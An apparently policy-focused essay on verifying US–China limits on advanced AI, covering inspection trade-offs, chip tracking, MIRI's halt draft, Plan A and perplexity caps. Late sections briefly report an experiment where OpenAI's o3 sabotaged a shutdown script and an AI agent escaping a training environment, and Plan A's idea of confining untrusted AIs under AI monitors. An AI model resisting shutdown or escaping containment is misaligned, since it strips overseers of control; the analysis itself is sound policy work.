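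They are more convincing when they say that American institutions make secret cheating difficult. The Senate, for example, defended the narrow interpretation of the ABM Treaty, and no Soviet parliament could have done the same before Gorbachev's reforms. But those institutions did not stop Washington from declaring its own THAAD system compliant while still negotiating the rules, or from leaving the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American companies would obey an AI treaty until the next president withdrew from it.

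Dodge and Hochberg also warn that a treaty stops a country that complies from learning about the weapon, while a country that cheats learns more. Negotiators can reduce this danger by allowing defensive research, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, but that gives cheats a ready excuse. The Soviets ran much of their biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, which claimed to be a civilian organisation.

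In several of these cases, distrust came after something else had changed, whereas the whole argument depends on the idea that agreements between rivals fail for lack of trust. Japan left the naval treaties once it wanted an empire that it could not defend with the fleet the ratio allowed. The United States left the ABM Treaty after the Soviet Union had collapsed and it had begun to worry about other countries' missiles. DiNanno's case against New START rests heavily on the growth of China's arsenal, and Putin suspended the treaty during the war in Ukraine.

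In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd (2007) also treats Cold War distrust as mostly a symptom. According to the publisher's summary, most of it was justified "because the Soviets were not trustworthy". Kydd rejects the common view that both sides were ready to compromise and failed because they misread each other. The germ-weapons programme supports him, because Soviet leaders approved its expansion before they signed the convention. A later change in the balance of power therefore cannot explain why they broke it.

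But trust can recover when a government does something that a cheat would be unwilling to do. Kydd argues that even states with strong mistrust can reassure each other, and the end of the Krasnoyarsk affair is a modest example. The Soviets gave up a radar that had cost millions of roubles and admitted they had lied about it. A senior American official called the admission encouraging and said such candour increased confidence. Distrust can also do damage. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called the extension of New START naive, arguing that Russia could not be trusted, but without inspections each country's planners have to guess at the other's forces and tend to assume the worst.

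Rubio wrote in *The next era of nuclear arms control* (2026) that Cold War treaties required both constant checking and trust between adversaries who had little reason to believe each other. The cases suggest that checking mattered more than trust, and that both mattered less than whether each government still wanted the agreement. That condition is hard to meet for AI. The naval limits lasted about 14 years and the ABM Treaty 30, which was long enough to be useful because fleets and missile defences take years to build. If an AI treaty had the ABM Treaty's six-month notice period, a state could leave it in roughly the time that now separates the best Chinese models from the best American ones.

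## Why inspection can itself threaten security

Two rivals who would both gain from a limit on AI could let each other check compliance. But governments have seldom been willing to open their factories, bases and laboratories to show that they are not building a weapon, and not only because they meant to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also see enough to help defeat that state.

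### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman model two states, A and B. B could arm in secret, and A could respond by building up its own arms or going to war. Both would save a great deal by agreeing that B will not arm, but the agreement must meet two requirements. Monitoring must give A a good enough chance of catching B to deter cheating (transparency), and it must not reveal so much that A would do better to use the information to attack or race than to keep the agreement (security). Greater openness improves A's chance of catching B but also reveals more to A. If deterring cheating requires more openness than B can safely allow, no level of monitoring works, and the two states arm even though both would have preferred an agreement.

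As a rough illustration, take the earlier payoffs, in which mutual restraint was worth 5 points to each state, racing alone 8 and a mutual race 4, and A needed a better than 75% chance of catching B early. Suppose that inspectors who achieve this also learn things that would help A win a race. A's expected score in a race is 8 points multiplied by its chance of winning, so A would rather break the agreement once that chance passes 62.5%. The agreement survives if inspections raise A's chance from 50% to 60%, but if they raise it to 65%, B should refuse the inspectors, and without inspectors A should refuse the agreement.

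States can avoid the problem if they can watch each other well enough from outside, with satellites or spies. Otherwise they need the other side's cooperation, and the trade-off applies.

In the model, if inspection leaked nothing useful, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. A would see any cheating at once and respond as it would have without a deal, and until then both would have saved the cost of arming. By this logic, even a decisive advantage from AI would not rule out an agreement. But the result requires near-perfect monitoring, which may be impossible for AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations in two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. No inspector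 could find every cluster of that size. A state that had paused its own AI programme might also respond more slowly than one that had never stopped.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, almost always at Saddam Hussein's palaces or at sites of the Special Security Office, the agency that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Access that would have proved Iraq had disarmed would also have shown Washington how to get past his guards. A response to an inspection demand can reveal a rival's intentions, but senior American officials mistook Saddam's refusals for evidence that he had weapons to hide.

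Coe and Vaynman go too far when they say that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, so proof of disarmament might not have satisfied Washington.

A state may resist inspection to hide a weakness rather than a secret weapon. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and the British Admiralty was sure it would hear of one without sending inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors had managed such checks in defeated Germany, and France wanted similar ones in any wider agreement. Britain refused, largely because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it did not want anyone to know. Ministers feared that if French inspectors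 saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Negotiators can sometimes make the trade-off milder, as they did during the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. American negotiators later devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had been resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. The two governments then signed the INF Treaty.

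The arms races in these three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off is at least a common problem. It is harder to say how often it was the decisive obstacle to an agreement, because a government that doesn't want one can always plead secrecy, as the Soviet generals did. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that whether the adversaries are ready to negotiate at all is a more basic question than how to share proof safely.

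### Why AI scores badly

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two scales. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, a close inspection will also reveal much that the agreement doesn't cover.

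| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do people use it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes, silos look different from space launch sites | For a few tasks | Treaties, at first without inspectors |
| Warships between the wars | Yes, by their guns and armour | Throughout navies and trade | Limits that spies could check |
| Nuclear technology | No, the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material | For a few tasks | Treaties with intrusive inspection |
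| Biotechnology since 1953 | No, the organisms and equipment are much the same | Across much of the economy | A ban without inspection |
| AI | No, the difference lies deep in the code | Soon, almost everywhere | Vaynman and Volpe expect failure |

States accept nuclear inspectors because inspecting a reactor reveals little about their other military capabilities. West German officials who objected to such inspections in 1967 worried about industrial espionage in the nuclear industry but did not mention their conventional forces. Biotechnology has no such natural separation between what inspectors see and other secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. According to War on the Rocks, disputes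 over biodefence and export controls also contributed to the failure of the talks.

AI falls in the "dead zone" mentioned earlier because it combines the detection problem of nuclear technology with the disclosure problem of biotechnology. An army that uses the same AI methods for logistics, intelligence and targeting would expose all three by letting inspectors examine any one.

This placement of AI is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied. They also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because it has no effective verification, but states did sign it, and the theory would look weaker if any signed agreement counted as a success. Chemical weapons are a more encouraging precedent. Chemicals are used throughout the civilian economy, yet the 1993 convention provides for inspections, limited at industry's urging to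 protect trade secrets. But chemical weapons, unlike AI, had only a narrow military role.

The difficulty of inspecting AI also depends on what a treaty limits. A large training cluster is an industrial site that needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power and a cooling system, so War on the Rocks places it between the nuclear and biological cases. If a treaty capped all training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose, inspectors wouldn't have to tell military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have done something similar by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost the vehicles' civilian value. A cap on training would also sacrifice some civilian value, though less.

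Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capability. For example, governments could promise not to use AI for certain kinds of attack and watch for the effects of such attacks. They concede that a victim could respond only after the damage was done. A delayed response may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would not help if the damage were loss of control over a superintelligence.

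### What an inspector in a data centre could learn

Suppose a treaty caps any single training run at 10²⁶ operations, and an inspector visits a site with 50,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site could reach the cap in about 58 days. The inspector cannot tell from a chip count whether it did, because the same chips could have spent those 58 days answering customers' questions. To find out, the inspector needs records of the work itself, which contain the site's secrets.

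*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists weights, algorithms and user data among the sensitive information at risk. Weights are the most dangerous to lose, because whoever copies them has the model. Algorithms would help a rival get more from its own chips. User data could include the work of banks, hospitals and the armed forces. Even an inspector who never touched a computer could note where the power lines enter and how the cooling works, which would help anyone planning sabotage.

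The monitoring equipment is also a risk, because the inspected state may suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspecting state may suspect that its rival has tampered with it. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that chips trusted by both sides are therefore probably unworkable, but that adversaries could agree to physical inspection.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military installations and other data centres, so that inspectors see less by accident. Governments would have to act before an agreement, while companies are choosing their sites.

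### Inspection that reveals less

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that shows one party that the other is following the rules while keeping both parties' most important secrets secure. The sensor at the missile factory worked on this principle, known as privacy-preserving inspection. Nuclear scientists have pursued it further. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) describes a Chinese AI system designed to tell real warheads from decoys, based on a protocol that Chinese and American scientists jointly proposed more than a decade earlier.

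For AI, the purest version is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of convincing someone that a statement is true without showing them why. A developer first publishes a commitment, a digital seal that fixes the weights without revealing them, and can then prove statements about the sealed model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method that lets an auditor confirm that the sealed model achieves a claimed score without seeing the weights. The auditor does see the model's declared architecture, which a company might also want to hide. Such a proof cannot show that the developer has no other, undeclared model.

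Researchers have demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs only for small models. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that proofs of a model's outputs still require research, because for frontier models the extra computation would be orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use. Proving how a developer trained a model is substantially harder, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a less elegant method that is perhaps closer to use. A device at the edge of a data centre would compute a short fingerprint of all data entering or leaving. The inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, through an optical signal that the operator could also watch to make sure nothing else was leaving. The inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and have the operator send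 the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing this.

Nobody has built the device, though the designers think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration model in a few months. The secure facility is a bigger obstacle, since the arrangement depends on both governments believing that the facility keeps secrets. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya calls moving confidential data into such a facility a key challenge. He also reports that almost nobody in China works on verifying AI treaties, so Beijing might be asked to rely on tools designed entirely by its rival's researchers.

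Inspectors could instead only count chips and read power meters, which they can already do without revealing an algorithm. Inferring what a chip is doing from the current it draws is still at the laboratory stage, as in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which uses measurements from an Nvidia H200. Baker and colleagues warn that such sensors could miss small-scale uses that fall within their margin of error. They consider interviews and whistleblower protection the methods closest to ready, though of uncertain effectiveness. They expect that states could evade the technical methods until much more research is done. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame.

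The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes almost the opposite approach in its Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Under "total research transparency", every AI researcher could see anything that any other AI researcher could see, while weights and customers' data would stay protected. Inspectors could not steal algorithms because everyone would already know them. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by an employee of the AI evaluation group METR, praises the idea but points out that it would wipe out some of the most valuable intellectual property in the world and give up a large part of the American lead. The blogger expects a more limited system of outside auditors.

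Auditors from a neutral body could in theory remove the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. But each side would have to believe that the auditors were impartial and had no spies among them, and Iraq had good reason to suspect spies among its inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification arrangements under two-party agreements. The United States and China would therefore have few precedents for using a neutral body.

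### Whether near-parity makes the trade-off worse

The closer two rivals are in capability, the more a small leak could matter. If the United States led by three months and inspections revealed know-how that saved China four months of work, China would be a month ahead. The same leak would only shorten a two-year lead to 20 months.

An agreement also needs more monitoring when the rivals are closely matched. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a main example in which a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan's model counts the resources that monitoring uses up but not the risk it poses to security. Including that risk would add to the problem, because closely matched rivals would have to open up more when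 a leak would hurt them most. This works against the earlier finding, from Roussel and colleagues, that a narrower gap makes a pause easier to sustain.

Other considerations make parity less alarming. Rivals who are close know most of the same things, so each has less to learn from the other. A rival that steals a model only catches up with its owner, and must add something of its own to get ahead. China would also need enough chips to use what it learned, and the United States leads by much more in compute than in models.

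The United States and China would want to protect different things from inspectors. American companies keep their best weights private and would lose most if they were stolen. The Chinese company Moonshot publishes the weights of its best models, so it has less to lose from theft. But Beijing may not want foreigners to count its chips and learn how short of them it is, much as Britain did not want the French to see its stores. Inspection limited to chips and power would therefore suit Beijing less than Washington, but shared research would suit it more.

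## Proposals for limits on advanced AI

How much an inspector needs to see depends on what the parties have agreed to limit. They could restrict the compute for training a model, the chips, the research, the abilities of finished models or the ways people use them. Each choice leaves developers some other way to make AI more powerful.

### What an agreement could limit

| The parties limit | Developers could still |
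|---|---|
| Training compute | Get better models from the same compute through better algorithms and data |
| The number or location of chips | Improve algorithms on the chips they are allowed, or use hidden ones |
| Research | Train larger models with methods they already know |
| Capability | Cross the limit by accident, because they learn what a model can do only once they have trained it |
| Deployment | Use a dangerous model inside the company or the armed forces |

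A compute cap is fairly easy to check, but it limits capability less each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after five years under an unchanged cap, developers could train models that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start.

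Finke suggests that governments might one day limit capability directly, for example by banning AI that can copy itself without human help. Such a ban would target the danger itself, so governments would not need to adjust it as algorithms improved. But developers have strong reasons to look for loopholes, and nobody has yet defined a capability level in a way that would withstand their efforts. A limit on deployment would interfere least with research, but it would do little against loss of control, since a superintelligence could escape from a laboratory before anyone sold access to it.

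### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. MIRI, a Californian group, has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop.

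The parties would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need official approval and could use only methods on an approved list, while smaller runs would need no approval. The drafters call these limits guesses, and they are far below current practice. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many operations as the ban would allow, and the 50,000-chip site in the earlier inspection example could reach that limit in 14 hours.

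Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. This supports the training limit because 16 H100s, even at full theoretical speed, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Governments would use sales records, power consumption, informants and spies to find chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

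The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on research that advances frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without the ban, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters as algorithms improved. The 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. Eventually, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous.

A single invention can also bring as much progress as years of smaller improvements. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about seven.

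Scher and colleagues would enforce the research ban mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The chip limit would do little to enforce this ban because researchers can develop many new algorithms on a handful of chips.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without wider enforcement would last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Members would therefore deny chips to states outside the agreement. They could impose sanctions on anyone who tried to build superintelligence, and take stronger action if sanctions failed.

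The draft also avoids much of the dispute over definitions. Its members would presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would count operations and chips instead of judging how intelligent a machine was.

Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They warned that it would be too weak once AI could automate much of AI research, because governments would then have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. That point may be close. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that developers could turn their existing models into a superhuman AI researcher through further training alone.

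### Plan A and a shared ceiling

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a story in which American leaders make good decisions throughout, while other governments follow their own interests. The forecasters call it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene.

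The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the scenario, the two governments make their deal in the late 2020s. They first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

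The forecasters estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, but the number missed could still be large. If a country had 5 million chips, 75,000 would remain hidden, more than in the 50,000-chip site. The plan assumes that each side hides as much as it can, and the forecasters calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Under one proposal, American and Chinese companies would train more capable models from the early 2030s, under a capability ceiling that both governments would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use millions or more of these AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Because the AIs might not be trustworthy, they would stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from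 other companies and countries would monitor them.

MIRI would wait longer than Plan A proposes before allowing more advanced AI. Plan A warns that a long halt could collapse, as New START and the Iran deal did, and leave everyone racing again. It also predicts that hidden projects would advance and that dangerous AI would need less hardware over time. A gradually rising limit would also make a hidden stock of chips matter less, because everyone else would be making progress too.

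But Plan A requires governments to share much more than chips. Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's, enough to threaten China whatever the ceiling on models. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to economic zones that all parties monitor. It ends with governments handing control of their nuclear missiles to AIs they have become certain they can trust. That would reverse what the American and Chinese presidents affirmed in 2024, that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

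Some readers think Plan A is too permissive about research. One objected in an online discussion that scientists who could still publish freely might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project replied that restricting what researchers may tell one another would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. Algorithmic progress is slowed in the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the group accepts that Plan S, a halt like the one MIRI proposes, might even be better than Plan A.

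### How a limit would end

Ending a limit suddenly could start the race it was meant to prevent. Suppose companies kept buying chips under a cap on training compute until they could train models with 100 times the permitted amount. If governments then removed the cap, training compute could jump a hundredfold almost at once. If they instead doubled the cap every six months, the same increase would take more than three years.

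Finke calls a rule for raising the limit a "relaxation condition" and a rule for ending the agreement a "termination condition". He examined eight sets of past agreements, including naval, nuclear and climate treaties, and found that none stated what achievement would make the treaty unnecessary. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

To write such a condition, the parties would have to agree on the limit's purpose. Proof that people could control AI might satisfy a government worried about extinction, but it would not satisfy one worried about unemployment. Finke gives most weight to whether a condition tracks the real danger, then to how much freedom it leaves each state, and then to how easily the parties can check it.

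The simplest condition for ending a limit is a date. Everyone can tell when it has arrived, but developers can prepare for it and start racing as soon as the limit ends. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that ending the limit is safe, because it would show only that AI had been safe under the restrictions. Someone who wanted the limit to continue could also deliberately cause an accident. Governments could ask a council of experts to decide, but might refuse to accept its judgement.

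Technical tests can mislead too. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total. None of them got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases, but after its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

He recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data centre. This would let members respond if an outsider started to catch up.

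This design is vulnerable to disagreement between the parties, because a state that expected to win a renewed race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. MIRI's proposed halt would continue until its conditions were met, including that alignment researchers had been solving problems successfully for years and their methods were widely accepted as working. This protects against a renewed race, but gives a state that has lost patience more reason to cheat or withdraw.

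### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies limit themselves by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The model's loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

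On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under their proposal, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

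Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute. A company that finds a more efficient algorithm can build a better model without exceeding a compute cap, but the improvement will show up in the model's perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR making a similar point.

The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149.

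Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he warned that a limit on loss would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

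Larsen and colleagues, who work on Plan A, add that companies could game the measure. In their most extreme example, a company could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens zero probability. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. If companies kept discovering better algorithms without using them, they could also advance very quickly once somebody relaxed or broke the limit.

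In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggested that companies limit the share of their compute that they spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, giving governments time to negotiate something more durable. Larsen and colleagues still want companies to adopt the limit, preferably with a neutral judge and restrictions on algorithmic progress.

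Both ideas are for companies to adopt and would not bind Beijing or Washington. To turn the perplexity limit into an arms control agreement, the two governments would need to agree on a test text whose mix of English and Chinese neither thought favoured the other. They would also need access to models before release, which is harder to arrange between rivals than between companies under one government.

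### The case against negotiated limits

Dodge and Hochberg argue that all such plans make a category error, because arms control works by counting weapons, whereas AI is a general capability. Both full designs largely avoid this problem, because inspectors would control chips and training whatever their purpose. However, the designs would therefore also restrict harmless AI.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors could not monitor the computing time, model weights, talent and electricity that matter in the competition. They have a strong case on weights, since no inspector could be sure of finding every copy of a file. They are less convincing about compute. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, which is possible only because few companies supply them. Having so few suppliers would also help inspectors. They point out that false paperwork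 and foreign cloud services already let China get around the chip controls, but that is a problem for their own policy too, and a treaty would at least let inspectors into Chinese data centres.

Alexander agrees with Dodge and Hochberg that an agreement would suit Beijing because China is behind, but he sees this as a reason to expect China to consent. They disagree about what the United States would lose. Dodge and Hochberg want it to keep a technical lead over its rivals, which Plan A would remove. The designers of both plans answer that a lead is worth little if nobody can control what the leader builds.

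Dodge and Hochberg don't answer that argument, though some of their own evidence supports it. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. They acknowledge that the experiment was artificial. Still, they conclude that controlling the spread of such technology is very important, then recommend that the United States go as fast as possible, which might keep it ahead of China but would not make a model that resists shutdown safer.

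Skeptics' broadest claim is that American and Chinese goals conflict too much for any meaningful limit. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that arms control between such adversaries is politically impossible. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a counterexample, at least for the years when both sides wanted it. Scher and colleagues expect a shared interest to appear if leaders come to believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, but for now they can only hope that leaders will believe this.

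Dodge and Hochberg's other precedent is Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. This is a more serious warning for Plan A than for MIRI's draft, because Plan A would give the whole world access to its models and make research public, while MIRI's draft would keep chips from states that did not join.

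### Who would have to agree

An American president could sign either agreement, but a formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. New START, which did not require any large industry to give up its main product, got 71 votes in 2010. The president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, as Obama did with Iran, but a successor could abandon it as easily as Trump abandoned Obama's. Congress would probably also have to pass laws to control private companies, and a ban on publishing research would face a challenge under the First Amendment. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and in practice it follows the Communist Party's leaders.

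An agreement between the United States and China alone would not be enough. Alexander describes the other countries that make chips as client states that the two powers can direct, but Taiwan, which makes many of the best chips, does not fit that description well. Plan A would put Chinese auditors in Taiwan's factories, and because Beijing claims the island as its own, Taiwan's government would have good reason to refuse them. Finke's version would include every NATO member, each with its own ratification procedure. Russia is not a founding member in any of the three proposals.

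Some company leaders might welcome a limit. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they would prefer slower progress but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. OpenAI says that it paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment, and that the pause put it at a disadvantage.

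Scher and colleagues wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to accept a halt. They proposed starting with information exchanges and other confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as leaders learn more about the danger. In Plan A, Washington changes its mind after several "Mythos moments", named after Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in early 2026. In reality, the discovery did not lead to a limit, although Trump and Xi discussed AI the month after Anthropic announced it.

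A worse shock might persuade the two governments, but it might come too late. MIRI's limits on training are meant to take effect before anyone builds an AI that can cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, but the governments may not be alarmed enough until such an AI exists. Plan A has a similar problem, because engineers would have to start building its monitoring equipment a year or two before the crisis that made governments want it.

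## Detecting a secret advance in time

Under any agreement, each government would want to know how soon it would detect cheating by the other. A *breakout* is one party's advance, secret or open, beyond the agreed limits to gain a lead. The *response window* is the time its rival has to respond before that lead becomes decisive. Suppose China could overtake a paused United States in 12 months. If American agencies took eight months to discover the breakout and American companies took two more to restart their programmes, the United States would still be ahead. If discovery took 11 months, China would overtake the United States before American companies could restart.

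A state that secretly breaks out of an agreement leaves its rival less time to respond than one that announces its withdrawal, because some of that time passes before anyone notices. American officials assessing verification of the START nuclear treaty in 1989 therefore separated three tasks, as Gan notes: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

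### Chips and data centres

In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the UN's scientific advisers identified computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody can build frontier AI without it. New chips are the easiest part to check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could track each new chip from at most a few dozen factories to a registered site. If that failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

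Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* located only about 15% of the world's AI compute, all of it at large American sites. Such maps cover China poorly. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, shows three Chinese sites out of 86. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, though outsiders can't tell how much.

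Satellites detect large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have them. Smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. The last two columns of the table below assume the same speed per chip as the earlier inspection example.

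| Size in H100 equivalents | Power use | What a satellite could see | Time to reach MIRI's training ban (10²⁴ operations) | Time to match Grok 4's training (5 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 400 years |

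Satellites would give good warning of violations if a treaty aimed to prevent training runs much larger than Grok 4's. They would be of little use for enforcing MIRI's far lower limit, which a site the size of a hospital plant room could exceed within a month.

Even the 10,000-chip figure is uncertain, because it rests on one piece of software that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state tried to hide its sites, nobody could rule out a hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues mention underwater data centres and hidden rooms inside declared ones.

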